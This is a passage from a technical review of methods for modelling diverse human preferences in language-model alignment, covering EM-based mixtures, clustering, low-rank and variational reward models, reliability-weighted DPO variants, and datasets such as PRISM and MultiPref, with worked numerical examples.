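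Spectral methods find the directions in which people's choices vary most and cluster people by their positions along them. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* uses a spectral start before EM, whereas earlier researchers used random starts. Without sampling noise, the main direction in the ten people's choices separates the two who like short answers from the other eight. But with a minority of 5 per cent, the main direction reflects the disagreement over jokes, so a spectral start has the same bias towards large groups as the likelihood.

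Moment methods choose parameters that make the model's predicted choice frequencies match the observed ones. In 2016, Zhao and colleagues developed one for mixtures of two Plackett-Luce models. They prove that it recovers the true groups as the data grow without limit, and in their experiments it was much faster than an EM-type algorithm and about as accurate. Jin and colleagues recommend moment methods as a starting point for Gaussian mixtures. Zhao and colleagues' method needs many people to rank the same four or more options, but chatbot data usually have different answers for every prompt.

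A developer could also use outside information to choose the starting point. Models trained on labelled groups in another dataset already differ in plausible ways, but starting from them favours groups that somebody has already thought of. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest starting from the annotators' demographics or having a language model make the first estimates, but they didn't test either option. Demographics work well if they track preferences. Otherwise, every demographic group contains nearly the same mix of tastes, so the first models are nearly identical and EM has the same problem as with a symmetric start.

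### Measuring agreement between runs

A developer can check how much the start matters by running EM from many starts and comparing who ends up with whom. Group numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison should use pairs of people. Let N be the number of pairs, A the number that the first run puts in the same group, B the number that the second run puts in the same group, and S the number that both runs put together. The adjusted Rand index is

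ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

If the second run had kept its group sizes but assigned people to groups at random, the expected value of S would be AB/N. The index is 1 when the runs produce the same groups and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

For the ten people there are 45 pairs. The first run has groups of eight and two, so A = 28 + 1 = 29. If everyone goes to their likelier group, the second run has groups of six and four, so B = 15 + 6 = 21. The runs agree on keeping the four who like long answers and jokes together, the four who like serious answers together and the two who like short answers together, so S = 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. AB/N is 13.5, and

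ARI = (13 − 13.5)/(25 − 13.5) = −0.05.

The two runs agree no more than chance would produce, although both improve on the pooled model.

Two runs can have a high index and still disagree about a small group. Suppose one run divides 100 people into groups of 50, 45 and 5. A second run finds the same group of 50, but it puts the original group of five with 40 of the 45 and makes the remaining five of the 45 a separate group. The index is 0.84, even though the two smallest groups share no members. A developer concerned about minorities should therefore also find the best match for each small group in every other run and divide the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one of them. The best match for the original group of five is the second run's group of 45, which gives 5/45, or 0.11.

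The likelihoods of the runs help to explain a low index. If the runs disagree and one fits clearly better, EM stopped at a worse local optimum in the others. If they disagree but fit equally well, the data may not determine the groups, as when people with exactly opposite tastes each give a single comparison, and better starting points won't help. The index also requires assigning each person to exactly one group, so people whose membership probabilities are close to one half can lower it by switching groups between otherwise similar runs.

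Chidambaram and colleagues report one set of results per method and don't show how the results vary with the starting point. Aouad and colleagues report errors averaged over 20 runs. Averaging reduces the influence of any one starting point, but it doesn't show whether each run grouped the same people together.

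## What can be used instead of expectation-maximisation?

Expectation-maximisation (EM) needs a chosen number of groups, a good starting point, and data that show which comparisons came from the same person. Other methods avoid at least one of these requirements. Some methods sort people into groups before any training. Others place each person on a continuous scale, or describe the whole population without looking for groups.

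### Clustering people by the answers they chose

Cluster DPO, the baseline that Chidambaram and colleagues used, runs K-means on the average embedding of each person's chosen answers and trains one language model per cluster. K-means places K centres to minimise the total squared distance from each person's average to the nearest centre. This clustering takes little compute, but it assumes that people who choose similar texts have similar tastes.

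Embeddings also capture what a text is about. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first 3 for answers about cooking and −3 for answers about programming, and the second 1 for long answers and −1 for short ones. Half the people ask only about cooking and half only about programming. In each half, some people choose the long answer 80 per cent of the time and equally many choose the short one 80 per cent of the time, so their averages for length are 0.6 and −0.6. Two people who ask about the same topic but have opposite tastes are 1.2 apart, while two who have the same taste but ask about different topics are 6 apart. K-means with two clusters therefore separates people by topic. Each cluster still mixes both tastes equally, so training on it is pooled training on half the data.

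The problem shrinks if prompts are assigned to people at random. With 32 random prompts each, people's averages for topic have a standard deviation of only about 0.53, and K-means can find two equally large groups with opposite tastes. A small group is harder to find. Separating a group with share η at distance d from everyone else lowers the average squared distance by η(1 − η)d². In this example, the reduction is 0.36 for equal groups but only 0.07 for a minority of 5 per cent. Splitting people by the topics they received lowers it by about 0.18, so K-means achieves a larger reduction by sorting people by topic if the minority's share is below roughly 15 per cent.

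Subtracting the rejected answer's embedding would remove the topic here, but clustering on choices can also create groups from chance alone. If everyone makes one comparison and picks between a long and a short answer by coin toss, K-means finds one cluster in which everyone chose the long answer and another in which everyone chose the short one. A mixture model with these two groups would fit the data no better than a model with a single group that chooses at random.

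This may have affected Chidambaram and colleagues' personality experiment, where each simulated user made one choice.

| Accuracy | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster DPO, two-way comparisons | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Cluster DPO, three-way comparisons | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, two-way comparisons | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way comparisons | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |

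The first two personalities cancel out in two-way data, yet Cluster DPO predicts both somewhat better than chance. A cluster of people who happened to choose outgoing phrases produces a model that favours such phrases, and the researchers scored each personality by whichever model suited it best. Together, these could be enough to lift accuracy above 50 per cent. Chidambaram and colleagues write that Cluster DPO with three-way comparisons beats EM-DPO with two-way ones. It does for the opposed personalities, but its average weighted by group share is 57.3 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for EM-DPO. On their survey data, Cluster DPO averaged 73.3 per cent, about the same as EM-DPO and pooled training.

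### Clustering people by how often they agree

Clustering people by agreement avoids the topic problem because it compares them on the same items. For every pair of annotators, Belay and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, on the texts both had labelled. They used one minus kappa as the distance between the two people and ran K-means on the distances. For tasks that allow several labels per text, they measured the overlap between the two people's sets of labels instead.

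The method needs annotator identifiers and items that several people have judged. When people write their own prompts, two of them almost never judge the same pair of answers, and Belay and colleagues leave open the problem of how to handle annotators with no texts in common. Small overlaps also make the distances between annotators unreliable. If two people agree 80 per cent of the time, their observed agreement on ten shared items has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

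Belay and colleagues used labels for texts, so their results are only indirect evidence about comparisons between answers. They trained a model on each cluster's majority label and combined the models' predictions by voting. In 11 of the 15 datasets where they could form clusters, this gave a higher macro F1 score (F1 averaged over the possible labels) than one model trained on everyone's majority label.

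The three largest gains, of 22 to 30 points, look like failures of the baseline, which scored about the same as a model that gives every text the same label. For Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the baseline scored 23.5, and labelling every text negative would score about 23.7. For Mozambican Portuguese, its 26.5 matches the score for always answering "neutral", and for English hate speech, its 47.4 is almost exactly the score for never detecting hate speech. In the other 12 datasets, clustering gained 4.3 points on average, with eight gains and four losses.

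All these scores measure agreement with the majority label. A cluster's model that perfectly captured a minority's view would be marked wrong wherever that view differed from the majority's, so the experiment doesn't show whether clustering served small groups.

### Giving each person a mix of shared tastes

Instead of assigning people to groups, a developer can describe each person as a mix of a few tastes that everyone shares. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a table P with one row per person and one column per answer, where each cell is the reward that the person gives the answer. They assume that

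P = WR,

where R contains B shared reward functions and W contains each person's weights for them. For a language model, person i's reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y),

with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Suppose one shared function gives long answers 2.20 more than short ones, and another gives answers with a joke 2.20 more than serious ones.

| Weight on length / on jokes | Long over short | Joke over serious | Long and serious over short and joking |
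|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0 / 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The person in the middle row actually likes both features moderately. In EM, a membership probability of one half means instead that the person belongs wholly to one group and the developer doesn't know which, so more comparisons would settle the question.

Bose and colleagues fit the shared functions and each person's weights together, using the usual reward-model loss. They average the loss over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so a prolific annotator counts no more than anyone else. For a new person, they freeze the shared functions and fit only the weights. This second problem is convex, so the starting point doesn't affect the result, though it can when they fit the shared functions.

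If a new person compares long, serious answers with short, joking ones and chooses the long one four times out of five, the best weight on length is 0.82, with a standard error of about 0.25. After 20 comparisons with the same share of long choices, the standard error falls to 0.13. Fitting a linear reward model with 4,096 features to each person separately would take far more data per person.

People with unusual combinations of common tastes gain most from shared functions. If people can differ on ten separate questions of taste, each with two sides, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a mixture model might need a group for each. Twenty shared functions, one for each side of each question, can cover every combination if the functions are strong enough to make up for each person's weight being split across ten of them.

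A minority gains nothing if the shared functions don't include its taste. The weights can't be negative, so nobody in the table can be modelled as preferring short answers. The twenty judges who like short answers would need a shared function of their own, and training is more likely to produce one for a difference that affects many people. Choosing B therefore poses much the same problem as choosing the number of groups.

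*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar factorisation but describes tastes by ideal points. Each answer has a position in a space, and a person's ideal point is their favourite position in that space. People tend to choose the answer nearer to their ideal point, which is a weighted average of a few prototypes. If the prototypes are at length 0 and length 2, someone with equal weights has an ideal point of 1 and likes medium-length answers best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to the ideal-point models that political scientists have long used for preferences.

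When squared distance in the original space determines the reward, averaging the prototypes gives the same preferences as averaging their rewards, because the two resulting rewards differ only by a constant. Chen and colleagues first pass the positions through a neural network, so the two methods generally give different preferences. They suggest starting a new person at the average of everyone seen so far. A newcomer from a minority would therefore get predictions that suit the majority until their own comparisons moved the weights.

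Chen and colleagues report accuracy close to that of strong reward models on a dataset of summaries. They also warn that the annotators for many preference datasets follow rigid rubrics, which remove the differences in taste that the method is meant to find.

### Inferring a hidden position from a few comparisons

Fitting weights to each new person takes a separate calculation. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network, the encoder, to do this in one step. The encoder takes a person's comparisons and estimates a hidden vector z that represents their taste. The reward model takes z and the answer as input, so one model can score the same answer differently for different people.

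Variational methods of this kind express the guess as a probability distribution, q(z), and compare it with a prior distribution, p(z), that describes the population before any choices are seen. If Lᵢ(z) is the probability of person i's choices given z, training maximises the sum over people of

average of log Lᵢ(z) − KL(q ‖ p),

where the average is over values of z drawn from q. This is the lower bound that EM uses, with a continuous z in place of a group number. The encoder takes over the E-step, but it learns to guess from the comparisons instead of computing each person's exact probabilities.

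Suppose z is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and a person chooses the long answer with probability σ(2z). After the person chooses the long answer four times, the exact distribution for z has a mean of 1.14 and a standard deviation of 0.64, which gives an 86 per cent probability that they will choose the long answer next time. Someone with z = −2 has a true probability of 2 per cent of choosing the long answer, but after four choices of the short answer the predicted probability is still 14 per cent. The prior pulls every estimate towards the middle of the population, so people at the edges need more comparisons than others before the model describes them well.

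The encoder adds its own error for people who resemble few of those in its training data. However, the developer doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and a flexible reward model can still treat two regions of z as distinct groups. Bose and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that such methods need a lot of data per person and generalise poorly to new people with little feedback.

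### Modelling spread with no groups at all

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooled training ranks answers by Borda count, also proposed distributional preference learning. It gives each answer a distribution of scores in place of a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this as a way to keep the uncertainty and disagreement that averaging removes. In a simple version, the score of answer y is normally distributed with mean m(y) and standard deviation d(y), and the probability that people choose answer 1 is the probability that a score drawn for it exceeds one drawn for answer 2:

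P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(d₁² + d₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that answer A has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and answer B has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Each wins 69 per cent of comparisons with an answer whose score is always 0. Against an answer that always scores 1, A wins 50 per cent and B wins 31 per cent. Comparisons with several alternatives can thus separate a divisive answer from a mildly popular one, and a developer can avoid answers whose scores are often very low.

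This method works without identifiers, so it can't show who gave the low scores or whether the people who dislike one answer also dislike another. It also can't distinguish disagreement between people from hesitation within one person. If half the people like long answers and the other half like short ones just as strongly, every two-way comparison splits evenly, and any amount of spread in the scores fits the data as long as the means are equal.

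Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let the strength of preference vary instead. In DPO, the predicted probability of a choice is σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in log(π/π₀) between the chosen and rejected answers, so β also determines how sharply choices respond to that difference. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and learns the distribution along with the language model:

loss = − average of log[average over β of σ(βΔ)].

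Imai and colleagues tried two distributions that allow only positive values, a log-normal and a gamma. With the log-normal, they approximated the inner average from 16 random draws, which made training about 2 per cent slower than DPO. The gamma version needed no random draws but was about 10 per cent slower.

Because β is always positive, σ(βΔ) is above one half either for every β or for none. MixDPO therefore assumes that everyone leans towards the same answer and differs only in how strongly. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences and not their direction. The model can't represent the twenty judges who like short answers. MixDPO also draws a new β for each comparison, so it doesn't treat a person's decisiveness as a lasting trait.

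The gamma version can even reduce the influence of such a minority. In ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, a comparison that the model ranks very wrongly still has nearly its full effect on training. With the gamma distribution's starting values, the effect is about half as strong when the model ranks the two answers wrongly by an implied reward gap of 2.2, and about a sixth as strong when the gap is 10. This protects training against careless mistakes, but it also weakens the effect of a minority's opposing choices, which look exactly the same as mistakes.

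Imai and colleagues compared MixDPO with pooled DPO on three datasets. They measured how often GPT-4-Turbo rated each trained model's answers above those of the same model before preference training.

| Win rate | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
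| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic's dataset, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic's dataset, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version is at least as good as DPO everywhere, though several of the differences are within the noise of a test on 425 prompts. The gamma version gains 11 points in one row and loses 11 and 17 in the last two. One language model judged all the answers, so the table doesn't show how minorities fare.

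Imai and colleagues measured how much more probable the Pythia model made the chosen answer than the rejected one, separately for PRISM participants of different ages, genders, education levels and employment statuses. These margins rose on average across the groups. But learning β changes the scale of the margins. If β halves, the margins must double to give the same choice probabilities, so wider margins don't show that the model ranks the chosen answer higher in more of a group's comparisons.

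The researchers also propose using the variance of β to measure how diverse a dataset's preferences are. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic's dataset and more slowly on the other two. Closely matched answers and careless choices could also affect it, so it is weak evidence about differences between people.

### Aiming only at the average

The Sign Estimator from Aouad and colleagues skips the groups altogether and tries to recover how answers rank by their average reward across people. Let Y be 1 if a person chose answer 1 and 0 otherwise. The method minimises

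loss = − average of (2Y − 1) × sign(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Each comparison adds −1 to the loss if the reward model orders the two answers correctly and +1 if it doesn't, however large the reward gap. The usual loss is larger for errors with a large gap, so minimising it also trains the reward model to match how often people choose each answer.

The guarantee requires a symmetric population. Suppose two answers have the same average reward and, for every person whose reward is g higher for the first answer, there is another whose reward is g lower for it. These two people's probabilities of choosing the first answer add up to one, so the comparisons split evenly. If everyone's reward for the first answer rises by the same amount, everyone becomes more likely to choose it, and it wins more than half the time. With unlimited data, a reward model that orders as many comparisons correctly as possible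 therefore ranks answers by average reward.

The assumption, as printed for general rewards, is slightly too weak. It requires the rewards for each answer to be symmetric separately, but the proof needs the gaps between the two answers' rewards to be symmetric. Three equal groups with gaps of 1, 1 and −2 can meet the printed condition. The two answers then have the same average reward, yet answer 1 wins 53 per cent of comparisons. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues assume that whole taste vectors are symmetric, which is enough for the proof.

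One example shows where the new loss helps. Half the people have the taste vector (2, −1), where the first number is their taste for length and the second their taste for jokes, and the other half have (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so on average people like length and are neutral about jokes. Pooled training gives less weight to the half with firmer preferences, and its estimate points about 13 degrees away from the average, towards jokes. The Sign Estimator recovers the direction of the average.

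With only two answers, the Sign Estimator and pooled training both favour whichever answer wins more than half of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues motivate their method with a population in which 70 per cent mildly prefer answer 1, with a gap of 1, and 30 per cent strongly prefer answer 2. Answer 1 wins at least 51 per cent of the comparisons however strongly the 30 per cent feel, so the Sign Estimator makes the same mistake as pooled training. The guarantee doesn't cover this lopsided population.

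The loss is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. For linear rewards, they prove that the error in direction shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Under that bound, halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most standard estimates.

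In the simulations with artificial personas, the Sign Estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences by 29 per cent compared with pooled training, although Aouad and colleagues also report 40 per cent. When they multiplied the variance of the personas' tastes by 12, disagreement was 18.2 per cent for pooled training and 11.2 per cent for the Sign Estimator. The Sign Estimator also did better than EM, without using identifiers. But the test measured only agreement with the average, which the Sign Estimator is designed to find and EM has to reconstruct from its groups.

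### Routing by prompt

Another kind of mixture has several reward models but chooses between them by prompt and not by person. *MiCRo* (2025) combines such a mixture with a router, a small model that sets the weights. In general form,

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σₖ ηₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)),

where the weights ηₖ(x) depend on the prompt and replace the fixed group shares. The method can learn from anonymous data, and it recovers criteria that matter for different kinds of prompt. If people want short answers to programming questions and detailed ones to medical questions, one reward model can represent brevity, another can represent detail, and the router can tell which applies.

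The router doesn't recover groups of people. The hundred judges disagree about the same prompts, so it would give all of them the same weights. At best, these weights would be 80 and 20 per cent, and the identifiability problems of anonymous data would remain.

The router can serve individuals if they say what they want. *MiCRo* describes training it on 50 examples per attribute, each with a description of the user's criteria. Someone from a small group could then ask for short answers and get them, even if the developer had never identified the group. This works only if one of the reward models has learnt that preference. If nobody has described a preference that a group shares, there would be no annotated examples of it for training the router.

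### What is lost without discrete groups

Dividing people into discrete groups gives a developer a list of members, an estimated share and a model for each group. The developer can use these to check how much the worst-off group loses and to train a model to limit that loss. The alternatives make this harder in different ways.

| Method | Needs identifiers? | What it gives up compared with groups found by EM |
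|---|---|---|
| K-means on chosen answers | Yes | Groups that depend on how people choose and not on what they read |
| Agreement-based clustering | Yes, and shared items | Any way to place people who judged different items |
| LoRe and PAL | Yes | Clear boundaries and group shares |
| Variational preference learning | Yes | Boundaries, shares and weights that are easy to interpret |
| Distributional preference learning | No | Knowledge of who dislikes an answer |
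| MixDPO | No | People who prefer the opposite answer |
| Sign Estimator | No | Everything except the average preference |
| Prompt routing | No | The link between a taste and the people who have it |

For LoRe and PAL, a developer can partly make up for the loss by clustering people's fitted weights. The weights describe tastes rather than topics, so K-means is less likely to repeat the error with the cooks and programmers. The developer would then have to choose a number of groups after all, and the clusters could include only minorities whose tastes the shared functions already represent.

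## Are the groups found real groups of people?

EM and the other clustering methods group people whose recorded choices are similar. Those people may share a taste, but carelessness, ambiguous prompts, forced choices between responses they liked about equally, and differences in which prompts they saw can all produce the same kind of pattern. A developer who confuses these causes may build a model for a group that doesn't exist, or discard a minority's feedback as careless when it reflects a real preference.

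### Four other explanations of a cluster

Someone who clicks at random chooses the long answer half the time. If a fifth of the judges do this, EM may return a group of 20 per cent that seems not to care about length. Attentive people who don't care about length would also choose the long answer about half the time. Random clickers and attentive people differ on pairs where one answer contains a plain error, because attentive people usually avoid the error and random clickers choose it half the time.

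Ambiguous prompts can divide people who want the same thing. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server, and the other plays along and shows a command prompt. Annotators who disagree about which is better may just have read the request differently. If some people habitually read requests literally, their choices will be correlated across prompts and they will look like a group, but that group would disappear if the prompts were clearer.

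When two answers are equally good, people who are forced to choose have to go by something else, such as which answer is on the left. People who always pick the left one are perfectly consistent, and they seem to like long answers if the longer answer is on the left more often. A developer can expose this by swapping the order or by letting people say they have no preference.

Differences in what people ask about can also create groups. Suppose everyone chooses long answers to medical questions and short answers to programming questions 80 per cent of the time. Someone who asks only about medicine will choose long answers about 80 per cent of the time, and someone who asks only about programming will choose them about 20 per cent of the time. A mixture model in which each group has a single weight for length will find two groups with opposite tastes, although everyone's taste is the same.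 A reward model needs only one group if it learns how the preferred length depends on the topic.

This is a risk in PRISM, where participants write their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some topics were related to participants' identity, though people of many backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic. Participants also continued each conversation with whichever model they had scored highest in the first turn, so the answers they compared later depended on their first choice.

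### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people judged the same answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They then sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

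| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
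| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Near-ties can't explain all of it either, because different annotators significantly preferred opposite answers on 11 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. But the researchers drew up their categories of disagreement from only 100 examples per dataset, and when three of them labelled 50 more from each, their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

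The table also describes pairs of answers rather than individual annotators. If annotators split over length on one pair, those who preferred the short answer may not prefer it on the next. Stable groups would produce these figures, but so would people whose preferences vary from prompt to prompt.

### What one split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a file of anonymous forced choices can reveal about the reasons for a split. For a given pair, let a person's lean be their probability of choosing answer 1 minus their probability of choosing answer 2. Three quantities then describe the population:

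- μ, the average lean
- τ, the variance of the lean between people, which measures lasting disagreement
- α, the share of responses in which the person has no strict preference

Their main theorem is that anonymous choices determine μ but not α or τ. Any values of α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fit the same data. The theorem assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either side. If they favour one side, μ is uncertain too.

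The hundred judges choose the long answer over the short one 74 per cent of the time, so μ is 0.48. The leans are 0.8 for the eighty and −0.8 for the twenty, so τ is 0.41. But anonymous data would fit any τ from 0 to 0.77. They would also fit an α of 0.52, with 48 per cent of responses truly favouring the long answer and the rest split evenly by chance.

Two kinds of extra data settle the matter. An option to express no preference reveals α, and asking the same person twice reveals τ, because

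P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ/2.

The table applies this to three populations that all split 50 to 50.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a strict preference that varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer answer 1, half always answer 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
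| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Among the hundred judges, two people disagree 38 per cent of the time, and one person changes their answer 18 per cent of the time. If 100 people judged the pair twice, the 18 per cent figure would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap would be clear. Saravanan and colleagues' general guarantee requires far more data. To classify one pair reliably when its τ and α are at least 0.1 from the developer's thresholds, it requires about 15,000 repeated judgements and 61,000 anonymous ones. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a developer would probably have to combine evidence from many pairs.

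The theorem about repeats assumes that a person's second judgement doesn't depend on the first. But someone who chose at random the first time may remember the choice and repeat it, which would look like lasting disagreement. A delay between the two judgements would reduce this problem. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data. They also point out that lasting disagreement can come from different interpretations of the task as well as from different values.

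### When a minority looks like bad judges

Some researchers use EM to estimate how reliable each judge is. The hidden variable is then whether a recorded choice is correct, where in a mixture model it is the person's group. *RE-PO* assumes that every comparison has one true preference and that each judge reports it with a fixed probability ρ, the judge's reliability. If p is the language model's current probability that the chosen answer is truly better, the E-step computes the confidence that the choice is correct:

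w = pρ / [pρ + (1 − p)(1 − ρ)].

The M-step trains the language model on each choice with weight w and on the reversed choice with weight 1 − w. It also sets each judge's reliability to the average w of their choices.

Suppose 100 people each judge ten pairs of answers, one long and one short. Eighty of them choose the long answer with probability 0.8, and twenty choose it with probability 0.2. In a mixture model, these people are a majority that likes long answers and a minority that likes short ones. In a reliability model, the long answer can be truly better in every pair, with 80 judges who are right 80 per cent of the time and 20 who are right 20 per cent of the time. Every possible set of choices has the same probability under both descriptions, so no amount of data of this kind can be used to tell which is correct.

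The reliability model would fit equally well if the short answers were better and the eighty were the bad judges. *RE-PO* starts by assigning everyone a high reliability, 0.9 in the main experiments, so the majority decides which preference counts as true.

Asking the twenty the same questions again wouldn't help, since both models predict that they will keep choosing short answers 80 per cent of the time. The developer needs pairs in which one answer is better regardless of taste, such as an accurate answer and one with a plain factual error. The twenty should choose the accurate answers about as often as everyone else if they merely like short answers, but should usually choose the wrong ones if they are bad judges with a reliability of 0.2. If one of them picks the accurate answer in eight of ten such pairs, that result is 4,096 times as probable with a reliability of 0.8 as with 0.2.

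Real dissenters probably disagree with the majority on only some pairs. Suppose a person shares the majority's taste on 70 per cent of pairs, has the opposite taste on the other 30 per cent, and follows their own taste 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of pair. They agree with the majority's preferred answer on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of pairs. A model that gives each judge a single reliability score can't distinguish them from someone who shares the majority's taste on every pair but makes mistakes on 34 per cent of them.

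The table shows how this affects one choice of a short answer when the language model gives that answer only a 10 per cent probability, p, of being better. The pull is the size of the training signal towards the short answer, which is 1 − p in ordinary DPO and w − p in *RE-PO*.

| Method and judge | Confidence w | Pull towards the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, any judge | – | 0.90 |
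| *RE-PO*, reliability 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| *RE-PO*, reliability 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| *RE-PO*, reliability 0.2 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

The partial dissenter has less than a tenth of the influence that ordinary DPO would give them. Once a judge's reliability falls below one half, each of their choices trains the model towards the response they rejected, so a consistent minority can end up worse off than if it were ignored.

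Reliability methods do catch real mistakes. In one case in *RE-PO*, the prompt asked for a single category number, but the recorded choice was an answer that went on to solve several unrelated problems. The method gave that choice a confidence of 0.04. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones. *RE-PO* treats the annotators in this tail as noisy, but people with uncommon preferences would end up there too, and an average win rate can't distinguish between the two.

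Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also assume that each pair of responses has a latent true preference, which can be for either response or a tie. For each of these three possibilities, they estimate how often each annotator reports each outcome when that possibility is true. They then average the annotator's three rates of correct reports into one score. They say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer on people, but their method drops the pairs it infers to be ties and trains the language model on one inferred preference for each remaining pair.

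With simple averaging of the annotations, 12 per cent of pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were ties. Using estimated reliabilities raised the figure to 29 per cent in MultiPref and 32 per cent in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues see the increase as the removal of ambiguous, noisy examples. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in the same two datasets to style, so tastes probably differ on some of the discarded pairs.

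A low score can also result from too little data. Huang and colleagues traced most scores below 0.4 in MultiPref to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so they treated each of the six annotation positions in a record as if it were one person. Each position may combine many people, so its score is weak evidence about any individual.

### Several orderings in one language model

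A mixture model can fit well even when there are no people to group. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and every model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

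Chawla, Thompson and Young first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the choices. Under such a ranking, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the models' choices broke this rule more than noise would allow. They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ordering, where one ordering is drawn at random for each new comparison.

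Many of the language models' answers took several orderings to describe, even on factual questions. One model ranked Denver third of the 50 cities by population in two orderings with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and 41st in its dominant ordering. These orderings all came from a single model, so they don't represent groups of people with different preferences. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items.

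It is more certain that a single ordering fails than how many orderings there are. In tests on synthetic data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, and some of its estimates are close to five. On comparisons of pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture did clearly better for moral dilemmas and half-lives but brought little or no gain for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could also look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence for the ones they found.

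They applied the same method to human choices about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. One ordering, with a weight of 59 per cent, favours saving children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 per cent, favours doctors, executives and other high-status people, and a third has the remaining 15 per cent. Because the mixture draws an ordering for each comparison, these weights are shares of comparisons, not of people. The same person may save a child in one dilemma and a doctor in the next. Only data linking each choice to the person who made it could show whether people keep to one ordering.

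### Datasets for testing groups of real people

A test on people needs to know who made each choice, and it is much stronger if several people judged the same answers.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 227 | Not identified |
| Judgements per person | Median 19 | Median 67 | Mean about 184 | Unknown |
| Same answers judged by several people | No | At least 10 people on more than 2,500 prompts | 4 people per pair | 3 to 5 people per pair |
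| Form of judgement | Score from 1 to 100 | Best of four | Better of two, or a tie | Score from 1 to 5 |

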